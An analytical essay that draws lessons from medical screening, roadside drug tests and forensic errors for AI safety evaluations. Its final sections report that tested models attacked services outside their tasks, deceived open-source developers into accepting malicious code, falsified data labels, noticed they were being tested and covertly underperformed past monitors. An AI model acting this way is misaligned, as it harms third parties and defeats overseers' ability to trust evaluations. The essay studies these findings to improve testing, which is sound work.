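A positive prenatal screening result is much more reliable for some conditions than for others. The FDA's *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022) gives a positive predictive value of about 90% for Down syndrome. For microdeletions, conditions in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing, the value ranges from about 2% to about 30%, with DiGeorge syndrome at the top of the range. In the studies that calculated a figure for negative results, more than 99.9% were correct.

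Rarity explains much of the gap. Down syndrome occurs in about 1 in 700 births and DiGeorge syndrome in about 1 in 4,000, according to Giddy's *The Limitations of Prenatal Genetic Testing*. At a prevalence of 1 in 700, a PPV of 90% implies a likelihood ratio of about 6,300. If the test had the same likelihood ratio for DiGeorge syndrome, its PPV for that condition would be about 61%. The real figure is half that, perhaps because a small missing piece is harder to detect than a whole extra chromosome, or because many women in the Down syndrome studies were at above-average risk, which would have raised the PPV for Down syndrome.

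A prenatal blood test can also detect a real abnormality that the fetus doesn't have. The DNA used to screen the fetus comes largely from the placenta, which sometimes has abnormalities of its own. A follow-up test of placental tissue could repeat the error, whereas a test of amniotic fluid examines cells from the fetus.

In a January 2022 *New York Times* investigation, *When They Warn of Rare Disorders, These Prenatal Tests Are Usually Wrong*, Kliff and Bhatia calculated that positive results from five microdeletion screens were wrong about 85% of the time. An extract on the Genetic Literacy Project's website mentions a 2014 study in which 6% of patients who screened positive had an abortion without a confirmatory test. According to the extract, people might skip that test because it can cost thousands of dollars and comes later in pregnancy, in some states after the legal limit for abortion.

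The FDA issued its warning that April. It knew of patients who had ended pregnancies based on the screening result alone, and of other cases in which a confirmatory test found the fetus healthy after a positive screen. Many laboratories had advertised the tests as "reliable" and "highly accurate." The FDA had not reviewed any of them, because it had generally chosen since 1976 not to enforce its rules on tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself.

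The FDA tried to change this in May 2024 with a rule that explicitly brought laboratories' own tests under its medical device regulations. A federal court struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA restored the old wording that September (FDA, *Laboratory Developed Tests*). The court found that the agency had exceeded its authority, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine, had opposed the rule with other health care groups, arguing that it could burden laboratories, hold back new tests and harm patient care. The government has since asked for comments on separate laboratory quality rules, and the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) responded in September.

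*Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74* (Rink, Dugoff and Kuller, 2025) recommends offering every pregnant patient the screen for Down syndrome and two other conditions caused by an extra chromosome. It recommends against routine screening for microdeletions, and instead recommends offering the diagnostic test directly to patients who want to know about them. However, the American College of Medical Genetics supports screening for one microdeletion, DiGeorge syndrome, when patient and doctor decide on it together, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Prenatal testing and screening for chromosomal abnormalities*.

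A judge model that scores transcripts on a long list of traits is like a prenatal panel. It may be right about most of the transcripts it flags for flattery and wrong about most of those it flags for sabotage, simply because sabotage is much rarer. A single accuracy figure for the whole list would hide this difference. Developers have enough transcripts to publish a PPV for at least the more common traits.

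Calculating positive predictive value (PPV) works less well for whole models. Nobody knows how many models in a thousand could help a novice make a weapon, so a developer can't calculate the PPV of a biology benchmark as the FDA did for prenatal tests. The advice to go straight to the diagnostic test still makes sense when a danger is so rare or so poorly understood that most positives from a screen would be false, provided a good diagnostic test exists.

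### Breast cancer and the harm of correct results

The worry with HIV and prenatal tests is that a positive result may be wrong, but breast cancer screening shows that a correct positive result can also do harm.

Lehman, Arao and colleagues (2017), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, analyzed almost 1.7 million American screening mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Their rates imply roughly these numbers for every 10,000 mammograms:

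| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 1,160 |
| Advised to have a biopsy | 200 |
| Cancer diagnosed after a positive mammogram | 51 |
| Cancer diagnosed within a year of a negative mammogram | 8 |

Only 4.4% of the women recalled had cancer. Most of the others needed only further imaging, which is much less unpleasant than a biopsy. This step spared about 960 women a biopsy, and about a quarter of the women whom doctors advised to have one had cancer. Women with negative mammograms don't get biopsies, so researchers limit verification bias by waiting a year to see who develops cancer.

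The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated screening. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) estimated that over ten years, about half of women screened annually would have at least one false alarm, as would more than a third of those screened every two years. A false alarm can lead to weeks of worry and, for some women, an unnecessary biopsy.

*Overdiagnosis*, a different harm, means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime, for example because it grows very slowly. The biopsy is correct, but treatment can only hurt her. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate their number from trials that randomly invited some women to screening and not others. Screening finds cancers early, so the invited group has more diagnoses at first. If the other group never catches up after screening ends, the remaining difference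 is overdiagnosis.

A panel of independent British experts reviewed the trials of breast cancer screening in 2012. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer and overdiagnose 129 women, about three for each life saved. The panel thought the program worthwhile but stressed how uncertain both numbers were. Most of the trials began decades ago, and treatment has improved since, so early detection probably saves fewer lives now. Later estimates of overdiagnosis also vary. Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022) put it at about one in seven cancers found by screening every two years. A woman who accepts these figures could reasonably accept or decline screening, depending on how she weighs a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer against a larger chance of needless treatment.

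AI evaluation can overdiagnose too. An auditing agent may find that a model deceives users in an elaborate scenario that would never occur in use. A hacking test may reveal an ability that few criminals could afford to exploit. Both findings are accurate, but the developer may respond with safeguards that block legitimate requests from biologists or security researchers.

Developers can't measure overdiagnosis as medical researchers do, because they have no unscreened group for comparison. Once a developer adds safeguards, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The developer could still measure some of the downsides, such as how many harmless requests the safeguards block. In mammography, a woman who accepts screening bears most of its risks and gets most of its benefits, whereas a dangerous AI model could kill people who had no say in its release. That justifies tolerating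 more overdiagnosis in AI than in medicine, though not an unlimited amount.

### Spectrum bias

Medical tests have often done well in early studies and then disappointed doctors. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein traced part of the problem to the choice of patients. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood that researchers had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. A study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers makes a test look good, because both groups are easy to classify. Doctors need the test for people in between, such as patients with a small tumor or another bowel disease that resembles cancer. The distortion from testing only the easy cases is now known as *spectrum bias*.

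Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 95% in a study of advanced cancers, but 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40%, or 51%, in a screening program where four-fifths of cancers are early, because the mix of patients is different. Specificity can fall in the same way when the people without cancer have other diseases instead of being healthy volunteers.

The HIV figures show a milder version of this. Among infections that the screen caught and the laboratories resolved, the antibody test detected about 98% in the six ordinary laboratories but 91% at the high-risk clinics, where more people had been infected recently. The clinics also used an older test, which may explain some of the difference.

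This lesson probably carries over best of all the medical ones, because it doesn't depend on a large population. The HarmBench classifier did well in Gao's study but did little better than chance on the harder answers that Schwinn and colleagues chose. Bloom's validation has a related limit, because quirks that its makers added by instruction are likely to be more blatant than traits a model picks up in training.

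Evaluators can fix this for a grader by labeling enough borderline transcripts and reporting results on them separately from results on the obvious ones. The problem is harder for whole models, because evaluators can confidently classify only old, weak models that are clearly safe and perhaps a few that have already done something alarming in a test. The model awaiting release usually falls between these extremes, so a benchmark that separates the extremes perfectly may be of little use for judging it.

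### Follow-up before screening

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. Its ten principles are still a standard starting point for deciding whether to screen. Among other things, they call for available facilities for diagnosis and treatment, an accepted treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Without these, people who screen positive are left worried and can do nothing useful about the result.

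Follow-up can fail even when a good test exists. *Challenges in HIV Diagnosis Algorithm* reports that at one laboratory, no nucleic acid test was requested for half of the patients with a negative or unclear second HIV test. The paper also cites a study in which 35% of patients with conflicting results never had a nucleic acid test, and 12% of those who did were positive. The researchers concluded that an institution misses chances to confirm infections if it has no *reflex* test, which the laboratory runs automatically without a doctor's order. Needing more blood can be another obstacle. In the study by Wesolowski and colleagues, the two laboratories that most often lacked the final result needed a separate tube of blood for it, while other laboratories could run the whole sequence on one specimen.

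AI developers often screen for dangers that they cannot quickly confirm. A biology benchmark, for example, can flag a model when there is no time for a laboratory trial before release. The developer can still run the benchmark under Wilson and Jungner's principle, because Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds allow treatment without a diagnosis, and safeguards can serve as that treatment. But the developer should decide beforehand what it will do with an unconfirmed positive. It could also copy the reflex test by reserving experts, laboratory space and time in the release schedule before it sees any scores. For a model with downloadable weights, the treatment must be ready before release.

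### Reporting results so that others can check them

Many early studies of medical tests left out the information readers needed to spot these problems. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, and the 2015 version lists 30 items that a study should report. STARD-AI, a 2025 version, covers AI systems that diagnose patients, not tests of whether an AI system is dangerous.

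STARD doesn't tell researchers how to design a study. It asks them to report, among other things:

- how they chose the participants, and how severe the disease was in those who had it
- the cutoff for a positive result, and whether they set it in advance
- whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other
- how many participants had missing or unclear results
- how much time passed between the two tests, and any treatment in that interval

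It also asks for a diagram showing how many people went through each stage. Wesolowski and colleagues give such numbers for HIV. They separately counted the 881 specimens that had no final test, so a reader can see that the screen's PPV lies between 79% and 81%. If they had dropped those specimens or called them negative without saying so, readers would not have known about this uncertainty.

Most of these items need no large population, so a developer could adopt them for a single model. Some already appear in system cards. OpenAI publishes its indicative thresholds and says which ones are preliminary. It would also be useful to report the interval between tests, because developers keep training a model while others examine it. Gemini 3 Pro's outside testers, for example, worked on an earlier version, which is like taking a biopsy before the patient's last few months of illness. A report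 could list which version each test used and any training between tests. It could also record whether the experts knew the benchmark scores before they judged the model, since Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that such knowledge can make two tests seem to agree more than they do.

The central item in a STARD report is harder to supply. It is a table that compares the screen's positive and negative results with those of the reference standard. *Cell-free DNA screening for prenatal detection of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, a study of DiGeorge screening at 21 centers, requested DNA samples to check every result, including the negative ones. One new AI model fills only one cell of such a table. Several developers could pool their results, with one row for each model that had both a benchmark score and a laboratory trial or expert-led attack. The table would be short for years, and models from the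 same family would not count as independent cases. But it would show outsiders how often further testing had confirmed a worrying score, and how few reassuring scores anyone had checked.

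## What happened when forensic presumptive tests were treated as proof?

A doctor who doubts a positive screen can usually order a better test before treating the patient. A better test also exists for American drug cases, and nearly every court requires it at trial. But most cases end before trial, so the police, the prosecutor and the judge may all act on a $2 roadside test without anyone confirming the result.

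### Why harmless substances change the color

A color test responds to part of a molecule, and very different compounds can share that part. Cobalt thiocyanate, the usual reagent for cocaine, turns blue on contact with a kind of nitrogen group that cocaine shares with many legal medicines. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Busted* reports that more than 80 other compounds also turn it blue, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners. *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023) adds that the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, stopped using one brand of cocaine test after finding that medicines such as Benadryl could produce a positive result.

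Officers make mistakes too. Some kits contain three vials that officers must break in the right order. Cold slows the color change, and flashing police lights make colors hard to judge. In one Florida county, deputies produced 15 false positives for methamphetamine in seven months because they had misunderstood which colors counted as positive.

Laboratories usually identify drugs by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. The chromatograph vaporizes a speck of the sample and separates its compounds. The mass spectrometer then hits each compound with electrons, which break it into fragments. A chemist compares the pattern of fragments with those of known compounds. Cocaine and Benadryl produce different patterns, even though both can turn a reagent blue.

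The Scientific Working Group for the Analysis of Seized Drugs (SWGDRUG) sorts methods into three categories by how well they distinguish substances. Category A includes mass spectrometry and other methods that reveal a compound's structure. Category B includes gas chromatography. Category C, the least selective, includes color tests, melting points and *immunoassays*, which use antibodies to detect a substance. Even a Category A method requires at least one other technique, according to a summary from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. SWGDRUG's *Approved Recommendations*, last updated in June 2024, describes its requirements as minimum standards.

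### How many people do the kits falsely implicate?

A study by Miller and colleagues, published by the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania, made the first national estimate. According to the university's announcement, *Report finds 'false positive' field drug tests lead to wrongful convictions*, about 773,000 US drug arrests a year involve a color test, and the tests falsely implicate around 30,000 people. The true error rate is unknown.

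| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drug arrests a year | 1.55 million | FBI data for 2010–2019, with statistical estimates for agencies that reported too little |
| Share involving a color test | 49.9% | Survey answers from 69 police agencies |
| Arrests involving a color test | 773,000 | The first figure times the second |
| Suspected drugs that contain no controlled substance | 3.7% | Average of seven sets of laboratory results |
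| People falsely implicated | 28,800 | The two figures above, multiplied |

The 3.7% figure is the least certain. It covers all the suspected drugs that police sent to the laboratories, whether or not an officer had run a color test first. Miller and colleagues explain that it could be too high, because a positive color test should make a substance more likely to be a drug. It could also be too low, because prosecutors may drop doubtful cases before a laboratory sees the evidence. The seven results ranged from 1.3% in Wyoming to 6.6% in Virginia. Applying those rates to the whole country would give about 10,000 people at the low end and 51,000 at the high end.

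Some local figures are much worse. In Savannah, Georgia, a laboratory found no controlled substance in six (15%) of 39 samples that had tested positive, but it is unclear how the police chose the cases. In Massachusetts prisons, which used the kits to look for synthetic cannabinoids, 38% of positives were wrong in one year. These percentages depend on what officers choose to test as well as on the kit.

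If the national share of wrong positives is near 3.7%, the kits have a positive predictive value of about 96%, far above the 8.8% of the grader in the 10,000-transcript example. That is plausible because officers mostly test things they already suspect. An error rate of 4% would do limited harm if a laboratory checked every positive before anyone relied on it, but across 773,000 arrests with few such checks, it can put tens of thousands of innocent people at risk of conviction.

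Miller and colleagues overstate their case in two places. They write that 773,000 people a year are arrested "based on" the tests, but only 24% of the agencies that use them said officers typically test before an arrest or citation. Most test afterwards, so a positive result more often supports a charge than prompts an arrest. They also call the tests possibly the largest known contributor to wrongful convictions, but they compare an estimate of all errors in drug cases, including undiscovered ones, with only the known exonerations for other crimes. Their estimate also assumes that 90% of the people falsely implicated are convicted.

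### From a color change to a guilty plea

In August 2010, Houston police stopped a car belonging to Amy Albritton, an apartment manager from Louisiana, and found a white crumb on the floor. The crumb turned a cocaine test blue, and they took her to jail. She recalls her court-appointed lawyer telling her that she could face two years in prison or plead guilty and get 45 days in the county jail. She insisted she was innocent, but took the deal within 48 hours of her arrest.

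Albritton served 21 days and lost her job, along with the apartment that came with it. Six months after the arrest, a chemist found that the crumb was not a drug. Prosecutors wrote to tell her in July 2014, but used an old address. She heard the result the next year, when ProPublica called her.

Waiting for a laboratory result can be worse for a defendant than pleading guilty. In Georgia, Dasha Fincher told deputies that the blue crystals in her car were cotton candy, but a field test indicated methamphetamine. She could not pay a $1 million bond and spent nearly three months in jail before a laboratory cleared her. Miller and colleagues also describe a jurisdiction where prosecutors used a positive field test to press people caught with under three grams to plead guilty to a misdemeanor. If someone refused, prosecutors filed a felony charge, and the sample went to a laboratory only after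 that.

Houston's crime laboratory kept testing samples after defendants pleaded guilty, although no law required it to. ProPublica identified 212 convictions following arrests by Houston police in which the laboratory had found no controlled substance. These findings contradict the head of one company that makes roadside drug test kits, who argued that an innocent person is "probably not going to plead," according to the ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests showed roadside drug test was wrong*.

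All 212 defendants had pleaded guilty, half of them within four days of arrest, and 93% had received a jail or prison sentence. The median time from arrest to plea was 22 days for people who did have drugs but whose field test had misidentified the drug or whose records gave the wrong weight. Most of the 212 cases involved less than a gram, so perhaps prosecutors offered short sentences that seemed better than waiting.

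For years, the laboratory's staff had emailed the district attorney's office the results that would later clear these people, but hundreds of messages piled up in an inbox. In 2014, after a newspaper reporter asked about wrongful drug convictions, a prosecutor named Inger Chandler went looking for the messages. By mid-2016, her office had struck 119 convictions from the record.

Many other places would never have found such errors. In a 2019 federal survey of 146 crime laboratories, 67% named plea agreements as a reason samples never reached them, and 46% said they did not test samples they already had if the defendant had pleaded guilty. Of the 18 prosecutors' offices that answered the survey by Miller and colleagues, 16 accepted guilty pleas before a laboratory test, though all 18 required that test before a trial.

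### What Texas, Colorado and North Carolina tried

In 2015 the district attorney for Harris County, which includes most of Houston, stopped allowing plea deals in drug possession cases before the laboratory had reported its results. Dismissals rose by 31%, mainly because the laboratory had shown that defendants were innocent. But defendants typically waited three weeks to see a judge, and those who could not get bail spent that time in jail.

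Houston police stopped using drug test kits in 2017, according to ProPublica's *Houston Police End Drug Tests That Helped Produce Wrongful Convictions*. The police chief cited the danger of handling fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and did not mention the wrongful convictions. Officers would instead judge by experience whether something was a drug. The county's chief public defender disliked the kits but warned that relying on officers' observations might produce even more wrongful convictions.

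Colorado lawmakers set up a working group on color tests in 2025 and passed a law the next March. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Colorimetric Field Drug Tests in Cases Involving Drug Possession* applies when an officer has used a color test. If the only suspected offense is the specified low-level possession misdemeanor or a city possession charge, the officer must issue a summons instead of arresting the person. Before accepting a plea to a possession charge, a judge must warn the defendant that these tests can give false positives and are inadmissible in court. The judge must also say that the defendant can plead not guilty and ask for an accredited laboratory to test the substance.

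The law does less than the headline of The Gazette's *Colorado becomes first state to ban arrests solely based on field drug test results* (2026) suggests. An officer can still arrest someone for the same offense by relying on judgment instead of the color test. The laboratory test is optional, so an innocent person who wants the case over can still plead guilty without one. This may help explain why the state's cost estimate, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1020* (2026), includes no new funding.

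A North Carolina bill summarized by the UNC School of Government would bar arrests based on a color test alone. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *False Positive* describes a pilot project under consideration in the same state. After a positive roadside test, a suspect could choose to go to a nearby police station, where a portable device would identify the substance. If the substance was legal, the person could leave without charges. These devices can cost more than $20,000 each, but a federally funded study found that they cost about as much as single-use kits in the long run.

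### The blood in the Chamberlains' car

Drug cases go wrong when nobody runs a confirmatory test, but in the Australian case of Lindy Chamberlain, a forensic biologist ran a second test and it was also wrong.

On August 17, 1980, nine-week-old Azaria Chamberlain disappeared from a tent at Ayers Rock, now known as Uluru. Her mother, Lindy, said that a dingo had taken her. Prosecutors claimed that Lindy had killed the baby in the family car, and they relied heavily on blood that the biologist Joy Kuhl reported finding there. In October 1982 a jury convicted Lindy of murder and her husband, Michael, of being an accessory after the fact.

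Kuhl screened the car with ortho-tolidine, a chemical that turns bright blue with blood and some other substances once the tester adds hydrogen peroxide. She then tested samples with antibodies that were supposed to react only with fetal hemoglobin, which made up about a quarter of Azaria's hemoglobin but makes up less than 1% of an adult's. Kuhl told the jury she had found a baby's blood in about 22 samples.

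One of these came from a spray of droplets under the dashboard. Two experts testified that if the droplets were blood, they fitted a spurt from a small artery. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Chamberlain Convictions (1987) found that the sample was very probably a sound-deadening compound sprayed into the car during manufacture. A microscope showed factory paint on top of it. The sample had at first not reacted to ortho-tolidine, and Kuhl had suggested that the spray might be soft drink. She reported a baby's blood because of the antibody test, which should have been more specific than ortho-tolidine.

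Elsewhere in the car, the screening test itself misled the court. Prosecutors relied on ortho-tolidine alone as proof of blood in several places, including parts of the seats and the inside of a camera bag. But copper dust also turns ortho-tolidine blue, and the car had spent almost a year in Mount Isa, a copper-mining town. The commission could not determine whether dust had caused these reactions. The experts who testified before it agreed that a positive result was only a reason to test further.

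The antibody test had several weaknesses. Any of Azaria's blood in the car would have been at least 13 months old, and the heat inside might have reached 80°C, which can change how blood reacts. Kuhl often lacked proper *controls*, known samples that show whether a test is working. She testified that the antibodies had never reacted with adult blood, although her laboratory had recorded reactions with six samples from people too old to have much fetal hemoglobin. She later said those reactions were not genuine. Nobody else could check her readings of the samples from the car, because the laboratory had destroyed the test plates without photographing them.

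Another scientist examined the car and Azaria's clothing for the commission in 1986. The same antibody method gave reactions in 18 of 32 samples, but he rejected nearly all of those reactions after further tests. Before the trial, an expert in London had tested material from the metal plate under the dashboard and found no blood, but the defense did not call him. The defense accepted that there was blood elsewhere in the car and only tried to explain how it got there.

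The commission did not accept that the tests had shown that a baby's blood was present. It thought there was probably some blood around the passenger seat, but could not be sure even of that beyond a reasonable doubt. Chamberlain had spent more than three years in prison. In 1988 three appeal judges, Asche, Nader and Kearney, quashed both convictions, citing the commission's "serious doubts and questions" about the couple's guilt. In 2012 a coroner found that a dingo had taken Azaria.

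### Drug tests for federal workers

US federal workplace drug testing also begins with a Category C method. A laboratory screens an employee's urine with an immunoassay, whose antibodies react with a drug or with the substances the body turns it into. But under rules from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a positive immunoassay cannot count as a positive drug test:

1. If the immunoassay result is below a set cutoff, the laboratory reports a negative.
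2. If it reaches the cutoff, the laboratory tests another portion of the same urine by mass spectrometry, which has its own cutoff. If this result falls short, the laboratory reports a negative, and the employer does not learn that the screen was positive.
3. If both results are positive, a physician called a *medical review officer* asks the employee for an explanation. If there is a legitimate medical one, such as a prescription, the physician reports a negative to the employer.

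For marijuana, the cutoff is 50 nanograms per milliliter on the immunoassay and 15 on the confirmatory test. The confirmatory cutoff is lower because the immunoassay's antibodies react with several related compounds, while mass spectrometry measures only one of them. If both tests used the same cutoff, the confirmatory test would miss many true positives.

The physician's review matters because a chemically correct result can still lead to a false accusation. Poppy seeds contain small amounts of morphine, so someone who has eaten a poppy-seed pastry can test positive on both the immunoassay and mass spectrometry. Repeating the tests would not help, because both correctly detected morphine.

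The opiate cutoff for urine tests was 300 nanograms per milliliter, and physicians were overturning most laboratory-confirmed positives after attributing them to prescriptions or poppy seeds. In December 1998 HHS raised the cutoff to 2,000 for both the screen and the confirmatory test. This reduced false accusations but made it easier to miss heroin users. HHS therefore added a test for 6-acetylmorphine, which the body makes from heroin but not from poppy seeds. The new test catches only some of the heroin users missed at the higher cutoff, because 6-acetylmorphine usually disappears from urine within a day.

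HHS had far more confirmed results than an AI developer has, and it knew why physicians had overturned so many of them. It also had a more specific test to make up for some of the lost sensitivity.

### Why did workplace testing do better?

Workplace testing is easier than roadside testing because the sample arrives in a sealed bottle and the laboratory looks for a short list of drugs under controlled conditions. But a better screen cannot be the whole explanation, since immunoassays and color tests are in the same SWGDRUG category. The rules about what happens after a positive screen probably matter more.

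One difference between workplace testing and criminal drug cases is who bears the burden of delay. The Department of Transportation, which uses similar procedures for truck drivers and airline pilots, generally forbids employers to take people off duty because of a laboratory result that a physician hasn't reviewed. The employer has to wait, so it has a reason to want fast confirmation. In a drug case, a defendant who can't pay bail waits in jail and can often end the wait by pleading guilty. The prosecutor then gets a quick conviction, and the laboratory has one less sample to test. Colorado's summons lets some defendants wait at home, which removes much of the pressure to plead guilty but doesn't speed up the laboratory.

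Workplace testing also requires confirmation before anyone can treat a result as positive. Most of the prosecutors' offices that Miller and colleagues surveyed required it only before trial, which few defendants reach. After Harris County began requiring it before a plea, many more cases collapsed. But the Chamberlain case shows that requiring a second test is not enough if the laboratory can run it without adequate controls or destroy the evidence needed to check it.

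The workplace program also includes checks for errors. Federal agencies mix blind samples, whose contents they know, with employees' specimens, and HHS regularly tests laboratories in the same way. A laboratory that reports a false positive can lose its certification. Police officers rarely hear about false positives from their kits, according to ProPublica, so they have little reason to doubt them. An AI developer that acts on screening results without confirming them would also rarely learn of false positives and have little reason to doubt its screen.

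Police could find out how often the kits are wrong without testing every sample. Miller and colleagues recommend regular blind audits of a representative selection of cases, including those that ended in a guilty plea. If 3.7% of positives were wrong, laboratory tests on 1,000 randomly chosen positives would estimate that share to within about 1.2 percentage points.

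## What happens when AI screening results are treated as conclusions?

Police often act on a roadside drug test because the laboratory result comes too late to matter. AI developers are similarly tempted to act on screening results when a confirmatory test is slow or doesn't exist. They can release a low-scoring model as safe without looking further, or classify a high-scoring one as dangerous, which the public may take as established fact.

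### When a clean result counts as clearance

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection were all vulnerable to stronger attacks and human testers. Most of these defenses had stopped nearly every attack in earlier tests.

Tests of a model's own conduct have the same limit. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked on hacking problems so hard that it rarely solved them. OpenAI had planted an easier way to get the secret string, which meant breaking into a service outside the task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

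On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." The planted-service test, for example, covered only two services in unusually difficult challenges.

UK AISI's results in the same system card support the warning. The institute tested Astra in simulated hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, for instance by inventing identities to deceive their developers into accepting malicious code. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. At the lower rate, an evaluator who made only 100 runs would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

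### A model can react to the test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or score low on purpose.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, which puts the true rate under that prompt below about 0.015% at 95% confidence. But in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how much Astra reasoned, it mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

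A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that UK AISI's challenges might be simulations, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in them. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, those attacks are weaker evidence that it is dangerous. UK AISI was still investigating this. It also noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

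When OpenAI simulated Astra on internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. To account for this, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol only on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misalignment. This is useful evidence that Astra's improvement over Sol is real. However, the method removes only cases where a model writes down its suspicion, and Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol and has more control over what it writes.

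Deliberate underperformance is a more direct threat to capability screens. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform covertly, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which limits what the model could do undetected, but deliberately choosing a wrong answer takes very little reasoning.

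Even a modest risk of deliberate underperformance makes a negative result much less reassuring. In the first section's example, a negative screen lowered a model's chance of being dangerous from 50% to about 5%. If a fifth of dangerous models recognized the test and scored below the cutoff on purpose, the screen's sensitivity would fall from 95% to 76%, and the chance of danger after a negative result would rise to 21%. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because those models would get the new ones wrong too.

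A model could also misbehave too rarely for a test to catch it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, raised this problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Suppose a model did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A simulation the size of OpenAI's, with 54,218 tasks, would miss it 58% of the time. If a company handled ten million tasks a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

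### Do developers' reports support their claims?

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually don't explain why their results mean a model is safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI still put it below the High threshold, without explaining why or what result would change that conclusion. Google reported six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro in biology and related fields, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

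He also thought that poor elicitation was making models look weaker than they were:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google raised its score on a test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts.
- Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 from an older version, though Anthropic says the two scores are not directly comparable.

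Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. But Meta's tests did not justify that conclusion, and they could have cleared a dangerous model.

The developers did give some reasons in their reports. Anthropic said it used certain hacking challenges to rule out danger because a model without the skills they test was unlikely to carry out attacks alone or help an expert much. It pointed out that real systems are usually more complex than the challenges and resist repeated attempts. Google said it cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not yet help consistently or completely with the key stages of making a weapon.

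Arguments of this kind are sound if the skill is necessary, the testers try hard to bring it out, and the model clearly fails. They don't help when a model does well, as o3 did, because the developer then has to argue that a high score exaggerates the danger. One commenter on a forum copy of Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds this way, arguing that real work requires long-term memory and continuous learning and the tests don't. Active Site's laboratory trial later gave some support to the idea that written tests overstate how much models help novices. But a developer that relies on this argument should make it openly, so that others can check it.

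OpenAI's reports have since improved on several of these points. Astra's system card gives expert baselines and thresholds for the High-level biology tests and says what evidence could change the company's conclusion.

Stein-Perlman suggests compensating for weak elicitation with a safety buffer, an allowance for how much better the model might do with more effort. The idea is sensible, but nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Doubling the score would have been about enough for RE-Bench but far too little for Meta's hacking tests.

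He also doubted that evaluations would affect companies' decisions much. Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI paused some work and delayed parts of the release because of its test results.

### Precaution without a verdict

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards included classifiers that block such help, along with more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

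Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic set no date for deciding whether Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was.

OpenAI took a similar approach to biology two months later, and was still taking it in September 2026:

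| Date | Model | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional action" |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High in biology without "definitive evidence" |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI is "treating" the models as High in biology and cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI treats it "precautionarily" as High in biology, pending possible laboratory trials |

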